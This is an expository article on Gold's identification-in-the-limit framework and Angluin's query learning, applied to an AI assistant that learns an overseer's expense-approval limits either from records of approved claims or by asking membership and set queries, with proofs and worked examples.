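# Learning human preferences by asking or by observing: what Gold's request presentation changes

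## The ways a learner can be given data, and how they apply to preferences

Preference learning means working out what a person wants from evidence about them. An AI system that books travel or pays bills for someone has to do this constantly, because nobody writes down in advance everything they would accept. Call the system the learner and the person the overseer. The learner can observe the overseer, by reading their past decisions or watching what they do, or it can ask them questions. Answering questions takes more of the overseer's time and attention than being observed does, so it matters whether the learner can learn preferences by asking that it could not learn by observing.

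In 1967 E. Mark Gold published *Language Identification in the Limit*, a paper in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from which data. It compared several ways of supplying a learner with examples. In one of them the learner sees only correct examples. In others it also learns which examples are incorrect, and in one variant it picks the examples itself. Gold was studying language rather than values. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a survey of the research that grew out of the paper, reports that he was partly motivated by the question of how children learn to speak, and quotes his aim as "a precise model for the intuitive notion 'able to speak a language'".

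### Gold's model

The model begins with a collection of possible examples. Gold used strings, which are finite sequences of symbols from a fixed alphabet, and defined a language as a set of strings. The learner has to find one such set, the target, which it knows belongs to a given family of sets. The process runs in steps and never ends. At each step a teacher, who may be a person or the environment, supplies one piece of data, and the learner names a member of the family as its current guess.

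A learner succeeds if it identifies its target in the limit. In his abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold requires that the learner make the same correct guess from some finite step onwards. Let L be the target and g(t) the learner's guess after t pieces of data. The learner identifies L in the limit if, for every permitted stream of data about L, there is a step N such that g(t) = L for all t ≥ N. It identifies a family if it does this for every L in the family.

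The last clause is the hard part, because it requires one learner to succeed whichever member of the family the teacher has in mind. Lange and colleagues point out that a single target poses no problem, since a learner that always answered with that target would be right from the first step.

The definition is generous to the learner in two respects. It does not require the learner to know that it has succeeded. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, observes that the learner can never be sure of this, because a later string may force a change of mind. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, a set of lecture notes for a Berkeley course, compares the situation to science, where observations can refute a hypothesis but never finally confirm it. (One-shot identification, a stricter standard, makes the learner stop and commit to a single answer.)

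The definition also sets no deadline. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, stresses that the step N can vary wildly from one stream of data to another and need not have an upper bound. By contrast, Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires its language after about 4,280,000 sentences. In this respect, an AI system that has to be useful within a month of installation is more like a child than like Gold's learner.

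### One target, three presentations

A small family of number sets can show how the ways of supplying data differ. Let the possible examples be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The family contains the set of numbers from 1 to n for each n. It also contains the set of all whole numbers. Suppose the teacher has in mind the set {1, 2, 3}, which we can call "up to 3".

Under *text presentation*, the learner receives only correct examples, and every member of the target eventually appears. The teacher may present examples in any order and repeat them, so a text for "up to 3" could begin with a million 1s.

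Under *complete presentation by telling*, the learner eventually sees every possible example, each labeled as inside or outside the target. The learner has no control over the order.

Under *complete presentation by request*, the learner names an example and the teacher labels it. Later researchers call this request a membership query.

The table shows the first six steps of a session of each kind. In the text session, the learner guesses the smallest set in the family that contains every number it has seen. In the other two, it guesses "all" until the first "no", and from then on it guesses the smallest set that contains every number that got a "yes".

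| Step | Text | Guess | Telling | Guess | Request | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | up to 2 | 2: yes | all | 2? yes | all |
| 2 | 1 | up to 2 | 9: no | up to 2 | 4? no | up to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | up to 2 | 1: yes | up to 2 | 3? yes | up to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | up to 3 | 6: no | up to 2 | 1? yes | up to 3 |
| 5 | 1 | up to 3 | 3: yes | up to 3 | 5? no | up to 3 |
| 6 | 3 | up to 3 | 4: no | up to 3 | 6? no | up to 3 |

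All three learners arrive at "up to 3" and stay there, but their data do not support that guess equally well. After six steps, the text is still compatible with "up to 4", "up to 1,000" and "all". In the telling session, the yes on 3 and the no on 4 leave only "up to 3" after step 6. In the request session, the learner asked about 3 and 4 early and reached the same point after step 3, though identification in the limit does not take speed into account.

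If the target had been "all", no learner would have reached such a point under any of the three presentations, because after each yes, some larger number could still have received a no. A learner that kept guessing "all" would still have met the definition, which requires only that the guesses become correct and stay correct.

### Two differences inside "asking versus observing"

If text stands for observing and request stands for asking, comparing them changes two things at once. A learner that makes requests gets negative verdicts and chooses its examples, while a learner with a text does neither. Telling is an intermediate case, in which the learner gets every negative verdict but doesn't choose the examples.

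Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, state separately that the source of data in Gold's text setting gives no examples from outside the language and that it doesn't let the learner ask whether a string belongs. Other accounts merge these two points. Pinker treats a stream of labelled strings as equivalent to feedback from a native speaker on whether a given string is acceptable. Merging them doesn't change which families of languages a learner can identify with unlimited time. Gold called a source of yes and no verdicts an "informant", and Johnson notes that the three kinds of informant in Gold's paper all make the same families learnable. But that equivalence is a theorem about the limit, not part of the definitions, and it leaves open how the presentations compare when time is short or some verdicts never arrive.

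A learner that receives a text can also be allowed to choose examples to ask about. *Distributional Learning of Graph Languages Generated by Fixed-Interface Clause Systems* (2026) replaces strings with graphs, which are networks of points and links. Its learner reads a stream of graphs that all belong to the target language L, and may also ask membership queries of the form "Is G in L?". An AI assistant learns in much the same way if it studies old records and occasionally asks its overseer about a doubtful case.

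The distinction matters when explaining why a system that asks has done better than one that observes. The gain may come entirely from the refusals, which an overseer could also supply by marking each proposal on a list yes or no, without the learner choosing any questions.

### From languages to preferences

Gold's model carries over to preferences because almost nothing in it depends on the examples being sentences. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, state it for any countably infinite collection of examples and represent the target set as a function h that assigns 1 to examples in the set and 0 to the rest. Johnson points out that a single "sentence" in Gold's sense can also include a description of its context, so one example might be "pay a 40-dollar taxi fare after a late flight" and another "pay a 40-dollar taxi fare on a Sunday".

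When Gold's framework is applied to preferences, the possible examples are actions, the target is the set of actions the overseer would approve, and the overseer takes the place of Gold's teacher. A text is then a record of actions the overseer has approved or performed, in which every acceptable action eventually appears. A complete presentation by telling is a stream of approvals and refusals that eventually covers every action. Under request presentation, the learner describes an action and the overseer says whether it would be acceptable.

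The running example is an assistant that handles expense claims and has to learn which ones its overseer approves. Claims are in whole dollars, with no maximum, and approval depends only on the amount. The overseer either has a fixed limit or has none. So the possible targets are "up to n dollars" for each whole number n from 1, plus "any amount". This is the family of number sets from the table, with the numbers read as dollar amounts.

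Suppose the limit is 50 dollars. With a text, the assistant reads a file of paid claims for 12 dollars, 45, 31, 50, 8, and so on. Every amount from 1 to 50 will eventually appear, and no amount above 50 ever will, but no entry marks 50 as the limit. With telling, the file also includes rejected claims, so the assistant eventually sees a refusal of 80 dollars and later one of 51. With request, the assistant can immediately ask "Would you approve 60 dollars?" and, after a no, "Would you approve 55?"

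In this family, each limit permits everything that the lower limits permit and a little more, and "any amount" permits exactly the claims that at least one limit permits. Johnson calls this pattern the Gold Property, and Gold's best-known theorem implies that no learner can identify such a family from text. The difficulty is that the file of paid claims could have come from an overseer with a 50-dollar limit or from one with no limit whose staff have not yet claimed more than 50 dollars.

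### Where the translation is loose

Approval is a yes-or-no verdict, so it doesn't show how much an overseer prefers one option to another. An overseer who would approve a 50-dollar dinner may still prefer a 30-dollar one, and the set of approved amounts doesn't record this. The omission matters because a common goal in AI research goes beyond staying within bounds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises that goal, describes the one-person version as acting to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. An assistant that knew the approved set perfectly could avoid every forbidden expense and still not know which permitted one to choose. To choose well, it would need a ranking, a reward function (a numerical score for states or actions) or answers to comparison queries, which ask which of two options the overseer prefers. Li and colleagues likewise treat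 "x is better than y" as a separate kind of signal. Their own learner finds out only that two examples have different verdicts, not which of them is the correct one.

Behaviour is also a doubtful substitute for approval. A record of what people did is a text of what they approve only if they never do anything they would, on reflection, reject. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values, and warns that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". An expense file that lists what the overseer spent on a bad week's travel has the same defect. Real files are incomplete too, because no office processes a claim for every whole-dollar amount up to its limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a stream which covers everything, as in Gold's work, is an idealisation.

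Gold also assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes, and even one mistake can make learning impossible. Imagine an overseer who accepts every supplier on an endless numbered list except one. If the text has no errors, the learner can succeed with a method that Shafer describes, always guessing that the excluded supplier is the lowest-numbered one it has not yet seen. Li and colleagues show that no method works if the text may contain a single wrong entry. A text in which each supplier appears exactly once would then be legitimate whichever supplier the overseer meant to exclude, because that supplier's entry could be the one mistake. Not every family is this sensitive to errors, but a tired overseer who approves even one bad claim does not fit Gold's model.

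Finally, a person's preferences can change, whereas Gold's target stays the same from the first step onwards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* includes preference change among the difficulties that even proponents of preference-based alignment acknowledge. If the expense limit falls from 50 dollars to 40 in a lean year, an earlier approval of a 45-dollar expense was correct at the time but misleads the assistant from then on. One such change only delays a learner that can tell old verdicts from new ones. If the limit keeps changing, no guess stays correct for the learner to settle on.

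## What proofs show about asking when time is unlimited

A short proof shows that the expense assistant cannot identify every possible policy from paid claims alone, even with unlimited time and computing power. Its steps also show what a refusal would add.

### Why approvals alone fail

If a learner reads only paid claims and succeeds for every overseer who has a limit, we can build a file on which it fails for the overseer who has no limit.

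The file opens with 1-dollar claims. If they never stopped, the file would be a text for "up to 1", so at some step the learner must guess "up to 1". As soon as it does, the file switches to 2-dollar claims. By the same reasoning, the learner must later guess "up to 2", at which point the file switches to 3-dollar claims, and so on for ever.

The finished file contains every whole-dollar amount, so it is a text for "any amount". On this file the learner guesses "up to 1", then "up to 2", then "up to 3" and so on without end, and all of these guesses are wrong. So a learner that succeeds for every limit fails for an overseer who has no limit.

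Shafer's proof of Gold's theorem starts with a learner that succeeds for the infinite set, here "any amount". For such a learner there must be some finite run of claims, called a locking sequence, after which no further claim of any size changes its guess. Otherwise someone could keep adding claims that changed the guess, and a file built that way could include every amount without the learner ever settling. Suppose the largest claim in the locking sequence is for 430 dollars. An overseer with a limit of 430 could have approved the same claims, and could go on approving claims up to 430 forever while the learner kept guessing "any amount". An assistant in that position would pay a 5,000-dollar claim that its overseer would refuse. Shafer calls this over-generalization. The learner has settled on a set that is too large, and no correct example can contradict it.

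Gold's theorem shows that no learner given only positive examples can identify every language in a family that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. The regular languages are such a family. They are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, and are among the simplest that computer scientists study. But Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reports that a learner with an informant, which tells it whether each string belongs to the language, can identify the context-sensitive languages, a much larger family.

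The learner can fail even when the claims are random. The file in the proof is less realistic, since its author picks each claim in response to the learner's guesses. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) describes what happens when the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution over the target set. If a family is identifiable from text, some learner's probability of error falls exponentially with the number of examples. If it is not, no learner's probability of error goes to zero for every target and distribution. In the expense case, claims above 50 dollars can be arbitrarily rare, so an overseer with no limit can look for a very long time like one with a limit of 50 dollars.

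Charikar and colleagues also study a learner that may name several candidates at each step and succeeds if, from some step on, its list always includes the target. Two candidates are enough for the expense family, where the assistant lists "any amount" and "up to the largest amount paid so far". If the overseer has no limit, the first is always right. If there is a limit, the second becomes right once a claim for exactly that amount has appeared. In general, Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of k candidates suffices exactly when the family splits into k smaller families, each identifiable from text. The assistant still doesn't know which candidate to act on, but it knows that they disagree about exactly the amounts above the largest paid so far, so a useful question would have to be about one of those amounts.

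### What a refusal adds

The method from the earlier table succeeds for every overseer in the expense family under complete presentation by telling. The learner guesses "any amount" until the first refusal, then "up to the largest amount approved so far". If the limit is 50 dollars, the guess stays at "up to 50" once the learner has seen both a refusal and the approval of a 50-dollar claim.

For this family, the method needs only one refusal, which excludes "any amount". After that, approvals are enough, although other families need more refusals.

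Li and colleagues credit Gold with the general result that a learner who receives every verdict can identify any countable family, meaning any family whose members fit in a numbered list L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. Every family whose members have finite written descriptions is countable. The learner guesses the first member of the list that agrees with all the verdicts so far. Suppose the target first appears at place z. Each earlier member differs from the target on at least one example, and the verdict on that example eventually rules that member out. Only finitely many members come before place z, so after finitely many steps all of them have been ruled out, and the learner guesses the target from then on.

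The same method fails with a text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the learner gets stuck if an earlier member of the list contains the whole target and more, because no correct example ever contradicts it. Rearranging the list of expense policies doesn't help, because only finitely many limits can come before "any amount", and the assistant never gets past "any amount" to the limits after it.

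### When approvals are enough

Some families have no such difficulty, and Dana Angluin proved in 1980 exactly which ones. A countable family is identifiable from text if and only if every member has what she called a tell-tale. A tell-tale for a member L is a finite set T of examples from L such that no member of the family both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Li and colleagues use this version of the condition, which puts no bound on the learner's computing power. If the learner has to be a computer program, Shafer's version adds that some program must be able to list the tell-tales.

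Among the expense policies, the single amount 50 is a tell-tale for "up to 50", because every policy that permits 50 dollars also permits every smaller amount. "Any amount" has no tell-tale, because every finite set of amounts has a largest member m, and "up to m" contains the whole set but is smaller than "any amount".

If company rules guarantee that every overseer has some limit, "any amount" is no longer in the family, and every remaining policy has a tell-tale. The assistant can then guess that the limit is the largest amount paid so far. A weaker guarantee, that any limit is at most 10,000 dollars, also works. "Any amount" can then stay in the family, because a paid claim for 10,001 dollars is a tell-tale for it. Prior knowledge about overseers can thus replace refusals, but if that knowledge is wrong, the theorem no longer guarantees that the assistant will avoid over-generalising.

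The proof that tell-tales suffice modifies the method of going through a list. The learner now guesses the first member that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. If the tell-tale of a wrong member L listed before the target has appeared, the target contains that tell-tale, so by definition the target cannot lie strictly inside L. The target must therefore contain an example outside L, which rules L out when it arrives. Eventually no wrong member before the target qualifies and the target's own tell-tale has appeared, so the learner guesses the target from then on.

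The converse follows from locking sequences. If a learner identifies L from text, there is a locking sequence for L, a finite run of examples from L after which no further example from L changes the learner's guess. The examples in that run form a tell-tale. If some member L′ that is a proper subset of L contained them all, a text for L′ could begin with the same run, and the learner would keep guessing L and never identify L′.

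A family with finitely many members always satisfies the condition, but even then no fixed number of examples is guaranteed to be enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. Similarly, suppose one overseer approves expense claims of any amount and another approves only even amounts. The assistant can guess "even amounts" until it sees an odd one, but the first odd claim may come after a thousand even ones or a million.

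### Why asking and being told are equivalent

To prove that choosing the examples makes no further family identifiable, one converts each kind of learner into the other.

Any learner that succeeds by asking can be turned into one that succeeds by being told. The new learner runs the asking learner as a subroutine. When the subroutine asks about an example, the new learner looks for the verdict among those that have already arrived. If it isn't there, the new learner repeats its latest guess until the verdict arrives, which takes finitely many steps because the stream is complete. The subroutine therefore receives the same true answers it would have received by asking directly, and it makes the same guesses in the same order, only more slowly. Those guesses eventually become correct and stay correct, so the new learner's do too.

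In the reverse direction, a learner that succeeds by being told can be turned into one that succeeds by asking. The new learner asks about all possible examples one at a time, in a fixed order. The expense assistant, for instance, would ask about 1 dollar, then 2 dollars, then 3. Each answer is passed to the original learner as if the teacher had volunteered it. The questions eventually cover every example, so the answers form a complete presentation by telling, and the original learner succeeds on every such presentation.

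The equivalence is unsurprising if learners have unlimited computing power. Under either presentation, every countable family is identifiable and no uncountable family is, because there are only countably many finite records of data and a learner can attach only one guess to each. The conversions are more informative when the learner has to be a program. They turn any program that works under one presentation into a program that works under the other, so asking gives computable learners no advantage either.

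The equivalence leaves out how long the learner must wait. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, study a learner that reads a text and may also ask one membership query at each step. They prove that such a learner can identify any countable family, and that the step at which it settles depends on the target but not on the order of the text. The learner can do this by asking its questions in its own fixed order, which determines when the verdicts it needs arrive. A learner that only receives verdicts has no such guarantee, because the teacher can always put the decisive one later. Identification in the limit is too coarse a standard for comparing how many questions are needed or what changes if the learner must stop and commit to an answer.

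### When some cases never come up

Converting a learner that asks for verdicts into one that waits to be told them depends on the overseer eventually judging every possible case. Otherwise, the learner may wait forever.

Suppose that no employee ever submits a claim above 200 dollars. An overseer with a limit of 300 dollars and one with a limit of 500 would both approve every claim. An assistant that sees only these verdicts will make the same guesses for either overseer, and the guesses can't be right for both, however many verdicts it sees. It can tell the two apart by asking whether the overseer would approve a claim for 400 dollars.

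In general, let D be the set of cases that the overseer ever judges, and let h and g be two possible targets, each assigning 1 to the approved cases and 0 to the rest. If h(x) = g(x) for every x in D, no learner can distinguish h from g using verdicts on D. A learner that can ask about hypothetical cases is not confined to D, provided that the overseer can judge them as reliably as cases that have occurred.

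A mistake about 400-dollar claims is harmless as long as nobody submits one. It stops being harmless if the company opens an office in a more expensive city, or if the assistant gains permission to book travel itself and so begins to create cases that its file never contained.

The overseer could also remove the gap without taking questions, by writing down verdicts on a few invented claims of 250, 400 and 600 dollars. In this example, any set of verdicts that covers the right cases would work. Letting the learner choose the cases is one way to get such a set, and it is especially useful when the overseer doesn't know which cases the learner is unsure of.

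### When only a difference in verdicts is known

Some feedback shows that the overseer approved one of two cases and refused the other, but not which is which. An audit note, for example, might record only that two claims received opposite decisions. Li and colleagues analyse streams of such contrastive pairs. Every approved case must appear in at least one pair, but some refused cases may never appear.

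For some families, the assistant can learn without the missing direction. Suppose every overseer approves claims up to some limit, and the assistant learns that claims for 40 and 60 dollars received different verdicts. The 40-dollar claim must be the approved one. If the limit is 50 dollars, a 50-dollar claim eventually appears in a pair with a larger one, so the assistant can guess that the limit is the largest amount that has been the smaller member of a pair.

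For other families the loss is complete. An overseer who approves only domestic suppliers and one who approves only foreign suppliers generate the same valid pairs, since each pair consists of one domestic and one foreign supplier. With a text, a single approved supplier would show which overseer it came from. The same problem arises for any two overseers who have no approved case in common, even if they both refuse some of the same cases. For such overseers, Li and colleagues construct a stream in which every pair contains one case that only the first overseer approves and one that only the second approves.

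Their exact condition adds one requirement to Angluin's. If neither of two sets in the family contains the other, they must share at least one example and together cover all possible examples. Suppose the two sets are the cases that two overseers approve, and x is a case that both approve. A pair containing x is valid for both overseers only if both refuse its other member. If the two sets cover everything, there is no such case, so the first pair that contains x rules out one of the overseers. With correct data, then, a learner can identify strictly fewer families from pairs than from text.

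Errors change this ranking. For the overseer who accepts every supplier on an endless list except one, a single wrong entry in a text can make learning impossible. In a contrastive presentation, every correct pair must contain the excluded supplier, since only that supplier has a negative verdict. The learner counts how many pairs omit each supplier and guesses the one with the lowest count. Only corrupted pairs omit the excluded supplier, so its count stops rising if there are finitely many errors. Every other supplier's count keeps rising, because correct pairs keep matching the excluded supplier with new partners, and nearly all of these pairs omit any given other supplier. The method works for any finite number of errors, even if the learner doesn't know the number in advance.

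This resistance to errors is far from universal. Li and colleagues show that to tolerate k corrupted pairs, any two sets of which neither contains the other must together cover everything and share at least 2k + 1 examples. Each set also needs a finite tell-tale from which every smaller set in the family omits at least 2k + 1 examples. Expense limits fail the second requirement even when k is 1, because "up to 49" omits only one of the amounts in "up to 50". If the number of errors can grow without bound, however slowly, any two possible targets have a stream in common. The positive results therefore don't cover an overseer who keeps making occasional mistakes indefinitely.

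### Acting acceptably without identifying the target

An assistant may not need to know the overseer's limit to stay within it. Suppose the assistant makes small purchases itself, each with an amount and a reference number, so that even an overseer with a 50-dollar limit would approve infinitely many different purchases. After seeing one approved purchase for 12 dollars, the assistant can keep making 12-dollar purchases forever without exceeding the limit. It still can't identify the limit from approvals alone, because the argument about the endless file applies here too.

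Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this easier task "generation in the limit." At each step, the learner reads another correct example and then produces one that has not yet appeared in the text. It succeeds if, from some step on, everything it produces belongs to the target. They prove that one algorithm can do this from text for every countable family of infinite sets, including families that Gold's theorem shows cannot be identified from text. The sets must be infinite because the learner would otherwise run out of new examples.

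In easy cases, such as the 12-dollar purchases, the learner can produce something that belongs to every set still compatible with the text. But in some families the compatible sets share only the examples already seen, so the general proof needs another idea.

As before, the family is listed as L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. A member of the list is *critical* at a given step if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier member that also contains them. The critical sets are therefore nested, each inside the ones before it. At step t, the learner takes the last critical set among the first t members of the list and produces an unseen example from it.

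Suppose the target is at place z. For each earlier set that does not contain the whole target, the text eventually includes an example that the set lacks, which rules it out. After finitely many steps, every remaining earlier set contains the target, so the target is critical and stays critical. Once t is also at least z, the learner picks either the target or a later critical set, which lies inside the target, so its members are acceptable too. The learner never finds out which of the two it has picked.

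To see how the rule works in the purchasing example, suppose the list starts with "any amount", followed by "up to 1", "up to 2" and so on. If the largest approved purchase so far is for 45 dollars, "up to 45" is the last critical set once the learner has reached it in the list. The assistant then buys only items costing 45 dollars or less. If the overseer has no limit, "up to 45" and every later policy the assistant uses are wrong, but all the resulting purchases are acceptable.

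Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm checks larger and larger finite parts of infinite sets, so it never has to compare the sets in full. In each check, it computes whether an example belongs to a listed candidate, without asking the overseer about the target.

The learner may sacrifice breadth to succeed. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the definition requires the outputs to lie inside the target but allows the learner to omit parts of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan observe that their algorithm may draw on ever thinner subsets. An assistant could meet the definition by buying 12-dollar items forever, even if the overseer would gladly approve a 45-dollar item that the office needs.

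Generation also differs from judging cases that other people bring. An assistant that makes its own purchases can keep to familiar ones, while an assistant that processes claims has to respond to whatever arrives. In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) compare generation with predicting the verdict on a given example, using two standard definitions of learnability for prediction. They show that generation is possible and prediction is not for some countable families, and that the reverse holds for other families. The theorem on generation therefore does not guarantee that approvals are enough for an assistant that accepts or rejects other people's claims.

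Checking another system's behaviour is as hard as identification. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a detector that reads correct examples and may test whether any given example is among a language model's possible outputs. The detector must decide, in the limit, whether all of those outputs are correct. They prove that a detector can do this for a countable family from text exactly when the family is identifiable from text.

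For one half of the equivalence, suppose a detector can identify the target. It can then compare more and more of the system's outputs with its current guess, and will eventually find any incorrect output. For the other half, suppose a working detector exists. The learner treats each candidate in the list as if it were the output of some system, and uses the detector to check whether all of that output is correct. It then guesses the first candidate that contains every example so far and that the detector currently accepts. The detector eventually rejects candidates that are too large, which correct examples could never exclude.

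Negative labels make detection easy in the limit. If the stream eventually labels every possible example, the detector can keep reporting that there is no error until it meets a negatively labelled example among the system's outputs. An auditor could similarly check a purchasing assistant by waiting for the overseer to refuse a purchase that the assistant would have made. Karbasi and colleagues regard their result as theoretical support for training methods that use human feedback. It does support the need for negative examples, but it assumes that the labels eventually cover every possible example, which no real feedback programme achieves.

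Generation is less sensitive to gaps in the data. Bai and colleagues consider texts that omit some of the target's members, possibly infinitely many, but still include infinitely many others. They show that these omissions don't harm a learner if its deadline for success depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. Li, Raman and Tewari prove that every countable family has such a learner. Bai and colleagues also construct families in which a single omitted example makes generation impossible, but the previous two results imply that those families are uncountable. Written policies form countable families, so an incomplete record of approvals is enough for a learner to eventually act only in acceptable ways, though not to find out everything the overseer would accept.

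Membership queries likewise don't make generation possible for any more countable families, since a text already suffices for all of them. For larger families, Bai and colleagues show that unlimited queries add power, but a fixed maximum number of queries adds none if the text is complete. To prove the second result, they replace the overseer's answers with provisional ones. The learner assumes that the answer to each question is no, unless the example has already appeared in the text. At every step it reruns its whole calculation with the updated answers. If the true answer is yes, the example eventually appears and corrects the mistake. Because the number of questions has a fixed maximum, only finitely many corrections can occur, and after the last one the learner behaves as though it had really asked.

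This argument applies whether the learner produces examples or names the target, so a fixed number of questions adds nothing to identification from a complete text either. But the text must be complete. In the office where nobody claims more than 200 dollars, suppose an assistant provisionally assumes that a 400-dollar claim would be refused. It will never see a paid claim in the file that corrects this assumption, but actually asking the overseer one question can provide the missing information.

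## What proofs show about the kind and number of questions

The proof that asking and being told are equivalent assumes that the learner has unlimited time and can ask about every possible claim in turn. No overseer would answer that many questions. Once questions are limited, it matters what the learner may ask and whether it has to stop and commit to an answer. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, set out the main kinds of question and proved how many of them a learner needs.

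### Five kinds of question

Gold's learner asks about one example at a time, and Angluin added questions about whole sets. In the table, L* is the target and L is a set the learner proposes.

| Query | What the learner asks | Example for the expense overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is x in L*? | "Would you approve a claim for 60 dollars?" |
| Equivalence | Is L the same as L*? | "Is your rule exactly 'up to 60 dollars'?" |
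| Subset | Does L lie inside L*? | "Would you approve every claim up to 60 dollars?" |
| Superset | Does L contain all of L*? | "Would you refuse every claim above 60 dollars?" |
| Disjointness | Do L and L* have nothing in common? | "Would you refuse every claim from 60 to 100 dollars?" |

When an overseer answers no to any question about a set, they also give a counterexample, such as "No, I would approve 75 dollars." The learner can't count on a helpful counterexample, because Angluin requires a method to work with any valid one the overseer gives. In the *restricted* version of each query, the overseer says only yes or no.

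An overseer only has to judge one case to answer a membership query, but has to compare two whole rules to answer an equivalence query, and Angluin doubts that a human expert could do that reliably. A practical substitute is to test the proposed rule on random cases that the expert has classified. If the rule is wrong about more than 5% of cases, the probability that it agrees with the expert on 59 random ones is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A learner that tests several rules has to use more cases in each test than in the last to keep the total risk of accepting such a rule low.

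Membership queries have their own drawback, because the learner must construct each case it asks about. In Angluin's example of an X-ray of a possible tumour, a program may have worked out which features matter but still be unable to produce a realistic image that shows them. It may then be easier to ask and answer a general question about a whole class of images.

### Having to stop

Angluin's learner asks finitely many questions, halts and names a set, which must be the target. This is called one-shot identification because the learner gets a single guess. Lange and colleagues report that one-shot learners with membership queries identify strictly fewer families than learners that passively read a text and identify the target in the limit.

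The family of all finite sets can be learned from a text, but not by a learner that asks about individual items and must then stop and give a final answer. For example, an overseer might approve a finite list of suppliers from an endless registry, where any finite list is possible. A learner with a text guesses that the list consists of the suppliers paid so far. Once every approved supplier has appeared, this guess is right and never changes. A learner that asks and then stops has asked about only finitely many suppliers. The overseer may have approved one of the others, so any final answer could be wrong.

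No family can be learned by a one-shot learner that asks questions but not by a learner that only sees positive examples. Suppose a one-shot learner asks some questions and correctly names L. The examples that received a yes form a tell-tale for L. If the family had another member that was a proper subset of L and contained all of those examples, it would give the same answers to every question, and the learner would wrongly name L for that member too.

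The result compares a learner that can revise its guess forever with one that can't revise it at all, so it isn't a paradox. The next table separates the source of data from the standard of success.

| What the learner knows in advance | Text, in the limit | Membership queries, in the limit | Text, one-shot | Membership queries, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is from 1 to 1,024 dollars | yes | yes | no | yes |
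| There is a limit, of unknown size | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The overseer approves some finite list of suppliers | yes | yes | no | no |
| There is a limit or none | no | yes | no | no |

Under either standard, asking succeeds in every row where text does and in at least one more. The appropriate standard depends on the decision. An assistant that handles claims every day can correct its policy next week, but one that signs a ten-year lease has to be right when it signs.

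Questions about whole sets remove the disadvantage of having to stop. Lange and colleagues report that one-shot learners with restricted superset queries identify exactly the families that conservative learners identify from text. A conservative learner changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. With the finite list of suppliers, the one-shot learner can ask "Are all the suppliers you approve among the first ten in the registry?" and extend the range until the overseer says yes. It then checks each supplier in that range, again with superset queries. The answer to "Do you approve only suppliers other than number 7?" is no exactly when the overseer approves number 7.

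"Everyone other than number 7" is not a finite list, so the learner is asking about a set that could not be the target. Lange and colleagues give a family in which the learner needs such questions. In an expenses version of their example, overseers with a limit accept only dollar claims up to that limit, while overseers without one accept every dollar claim and also claims in euros. The learner asks "Do you approve only dollar claims?", although no possible overseer has the policy of approving all dollar claims and nothing else. A no means that there is no limit. After a yes, the learner can propose higher and higher limits until one covers everything the overseer approves. If the learner could ask only about possible policies, an overseer with no limit would say no to every limit proposed, and the learner could never safely stop.

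### Counting questions about a spending limit

If the limit is a whole number from 1 to 1,024 dollars, ten membership queries always find it. The learner first asks about 513 dollars. A yes leaves the limits from 513 to 1,024 and a no leaves those from 1 to 512, so 512 possibilities remain either way. Each further question halves the number again, so one limit is left after ten questions. No method based on yes-or-no answers can guarantee finding the limit with fewer, since nine answers can form only 2⁹ = 512 different sequences, too few to distinguish 1,024 limits.

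If the assistant instead receives verdicts on random amounts, each equally likely, it must see both the approval of 50 and the refusal of 51 to be certain that the limit is 50. On average, one of the two appears after 512 examples and the other after another 1,024, for a total of 1,536. If no amount is repeated, the average total falls to about 683.

But the overseer could convey the limit with two examples, by volunteering that 50 dollars is acceptable and 51 is not. Learning theorists call the number of examples that a well-informed teacher needs in the worst case the *teaching dimension* of a family. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) applies this idea to program synthesis, where a learner proposes programs and a checker returns cases where they fail, and proves that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of counterexamples the learner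 needs. Ten questions are therefore few compared with the number of unselected examples a learner would need, but more than the number it would need from someone who knows both the limit and what the learner is missing.

The gap between questions and random examples persists if the assistant may get a small proportion ε of cases wrong. A spending limit is a threshold, and Wang and Dughmi (2026) use thresholds as their first illustration in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. The number of random labelled examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the number of questions in proportion to log(1/ε). Reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many examples but only three or four more questions. In the range up to 1,024 dollars, six questions leave 16 possible limits, and a guess in the middle of them is wrong about fewer than 1% of the amounts.

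If the limit can be any whole number, the assistant can ask about 2 dollars, then 4, 8 and so on until the overseer refuses. If the limit is 50, the overseer refuses at 64, the sixth question, and the assistant needs five more questions to find the limit among the 32 remaining possibilities.

This method fails if the overseer may have no limit at all. The overseer could always refuse an amount larger than those approved so far, so no finite number of questions about single amounts can establish that there is no limit. The learner can instead ask the subset query "Would you approve every amount?" If the answer is yes, the learner is done. If the answer is "No, I would refuse 3,000 dollars", 2,999 possible limits remain, and twelve membership queries are enough to find the right one. If the overseer mentions 8 million dollars instead, the learner may need 23. The learner always stops, but no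 fixed number of questions is enough for every overseer.

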